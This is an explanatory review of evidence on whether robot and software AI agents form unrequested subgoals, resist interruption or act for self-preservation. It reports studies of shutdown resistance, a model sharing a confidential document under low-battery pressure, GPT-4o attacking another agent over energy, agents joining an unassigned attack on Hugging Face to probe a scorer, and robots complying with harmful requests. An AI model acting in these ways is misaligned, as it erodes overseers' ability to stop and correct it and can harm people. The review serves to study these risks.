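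Such a policy can still do things nobody asked for. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions each. All six moved the arm every time, and five completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 30.5–94.0% of attempts.

Every one of those tasks was in the training data, so completing them is weak evidence of initiative. Jang and colleagues point out that the recordings never showed a robot waiting, so the policies had learned to produce a movement for any input. Adding a sentence that told the robot not to move without a task stopped none of the policies. Training one of the models on examples of holding still worked better. That model then never completed a task when given empty or meaningless instructions, but the arm stayed reliably in place in only one of three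 training runs.

Demonstrations don't completely limit what a robot does. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the report by the winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR competition, found that policies trained on a single task did not recover from mistakes, while the same design trained on all 50 of that year's tasks picked up fallen objects. This is a borderline case for the test. The recordings of one task may not show a dropped object, but other recordings show robots picking things up, and an instruction to put an object somewhere implies retrieving it if it falls.

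A language-model agent writes its plan in words, so it can name a goal that no robot recording contains, such as finding a charger or asking someone to hold a door. Its tools limit how it can pursue that goal. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model controlled robots through a short list of actions, such as navigating, picking up objects and speaking. When someone told it to fly to Paris, it explained that it couldn't fly. The researchers say that restricting the model to valid actions kept the robot safe. They did not study the model's alignment.

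In one experiment, a robot had to move every object to table 2. After moving them, it drove back to table 1 to check that nothing was left. Nobody had asked for this check, and it wasn't strictly necessary. But it probably came from the prompt, which told the agent to assume that its knowledge of the room goes out of date and to prefer gathering information when unsure.

### When a robot doesn't stop

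A robot that carries on after someone tells it to stop might be protecting its task, but one more ordinary explanation is that its training didn't cover stopping halfway. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with policies trained to avoid a particular task. The original policy began the task, and one of these policies then took over. Some rarely turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but did so every time they took over midway.

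A gap in the training data explains the robot's behaviour better than a goal of finishing the forbidden task does. Liu and colleagues largely removed the behaviour by adding training examples of holding still at every stage of that task. Policies trained on these examples completed the forbidden task after 1.3% of takeovers, compared with 99.7% for the original policy.

Stopping can also cause harm. Some of the policies left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. Designers may therefore have a robot delay stopping. In *CIRRA* (2026), a humanoid receives new instructions while it is working, and each of its skills is set to be interruptible immediately, at the next safe point, or only after the skill is finished. A robot with such settings could ignore a new instruction for several seconds because it was following its designers' rules.

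Sometimes the system misunderstands the person. *VITA-E* (2025), a system that lets a robot listen and speak while it works, obeyed an emergency stop in all 30 trials and switched to a new task in 28 of 30. In the two failed switches, the model didn't recognise the new instruction as a command and only replied in words. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate for emergency stops could still be as high as about 10%.

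Lima and colleagues describe delay as another cause. Their agent learns about events only when it checks for them between actions, so the robot can keep driving after circumstances change. The agent also checked irregularly, even after repeated changes to its prompt.

In one episode, the robot responded well to an emergency stop. The user pressed the button when the robot was about to hit a table while reaching for a screwdriver. The agent waited until the user released the stop and then tried again. When the user asked for a power drill instead, it abandoned the screwdriver. But none of the agent's listed actions could have released the emergency stop, so the episode doesn't show what the agent would do if it could get around one.

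Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that, in staged tests, a robot controlled by a language model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. It also reports that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

### Low batteries

Every mobile robot has to stay charged, so a low battery is a natural test for self-preservation. Lima and colleagues told a simulated farm robot to scan plants at three places and made its battery run low on the way. In repeated trials (they don't report how many), the robot interrupted the task, drove to the charger, recharged, and resumed the scans where it had left off.

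Charging was a useful subgoal that guided several actions and ended when the robot had enough power. It was derived from what the agent had been told, since the prompt had described the charging station and finishing the scans as instructed required power. The agent charged to 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs. Nobody had specified a level, so an arbitrary stopping point explains a full charge as well as energy hoarding does.

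In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put more pressure on the models controlling their small wheeled robot. They let the battery run low, made the charger appear broken to the model, and offered to fix it if the model did something undesirable. In one case, they asked for a photograph of a laptop showing a confidential document about staff who were losing their jobs.

Claude Opus 4.1 sent the photograph. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen, but gave the laptop's exact location. Tom's Hardware took Claude's response to mean that it would "break its programming" to survive, and said that an unstressed model wouldn't have shared the information. Sharrock and colleagues are more cautious because Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. Claude's message described the screen as an email inbox, which supports their explanation.

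The test can't distinguish acting to survive from simply obeying a request. Sharrock and colleagues don't describe a comparison test with a full battery, which would show whether Claude sent such photographs anyway. They also don't say how many times they ran the test, though the benchmark's ordinary tasks had five trials per model. The offer included repairing the charger, so the model didn't have to think of that itself. The standing prompt also instructed the robot, when idle, to "put yourself in the best possible position to be of assistance in the future", so even a robot that went to charge without being asked might have been following that instruction.

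An accident during early development led to the pressure test. The charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was at 19%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of increasingly theatrical text, including a musical, a therapy session and the line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", which the murderous computer says in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The instruction throughout was to return to the dock, and the published log shows no new plan, although that line might suggest rebellion if read alone. The model seems to have borrowed from stories about failing computers. The researchers couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge.

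A simulation without a robot also suggests that prompt wording affects behavior. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The other five models in the comparison never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared.

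The published averages are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks probably fell from five to one. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, GPT-4o may have been acting out the kind of scene the prompt described, or it may have treated self-protection as less important in a game.

### What software agents add

Software provides a much clearer case of an unrequested subgoal. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents worked towards that aim for days, and joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their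 own task to gather information for the others. Their interest in Hugging Face fell after they learned little about the scorer there, although many runs also ended around then. So language-model agents can adopt a subgoal that nobody gave them, and it need not involve self-preservation. But many of these agents had been given accidentally impossible tasks, and all were working in software, where such models are far more capable than they are with physical objects. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

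The incident therefore doesn't establish how the same models would behave when controlling a robot. Robots are slow and often have only a short list of actions, and there may be no scorer for the model to study. A model may also respond differently to the same request when it controls a robot than when it replies in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how six models responded to harmful requests in these two settings. The models refused 72% of the requests in text and 18% in 612 trials on a physical robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the robot.

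Missing information doesn't seem to explain the difference, because models given the same list of objects in text usually refused the requests involving a burner, a toaster and a brick. Here the models became more obedient when they controlled a robot, which is a different danger from pursuing goals of their own. A model's conduct in software is therefore a weak guide to its conduct on a robot.

### Staged tests and missing reports

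Almost all the physical evidence on self-preservation and interruption comes from situations that researchers set up. The main exceptions are the broken charging dock and the emergency stops in Lima and colleagues' experiments, which were real problems during laboratory work. None of them happened in an ordinary home or workplace.

Staged tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in normal use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

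Uuk and colleagues add that it may be impossible to collect such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test could cause harm. Their selection probably also favoured striking positive results, which attract more attention than tests where nothing happens.

The company accounts of robots in homes and factories discussed earlier mention no unrequested subgoals. How much that tells us depends on whether anyone was looking for them. If observers had checked all 420 of Figure's household attempts and found none, the true rate in that setting would probably be below 0.7%. But Figure counted completed chores and safety interventions, so a robot that moved away from a person reaching for its switch could easily be recorded as making a navigation error.

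Even a careful check of those attempts would reveal little about language-model agents, because robots with a separate model for each chore had little opportunity to form new goals. The language models in Butter-Bench had more freedom but limited ability. In one task, no model noticed in any trial that the person waiting for the butter had left their usual place. Whatever its goals, an agent that can't tell whether a person is there is unlikely to make plans that account for that person.

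A more informative experiment could give a capable agent a morning of deliveries in a building with a charger that the prompt doesn't mention. The battery would last easily in half the trials and only just last in the other half, where charging would be sensible but not necessary. Researchers could record the agent's plans and see whether it charged only when that was useful. They could then ask it to give up the charger to another robot, and compare its responses before and after it had finished its deliveries.
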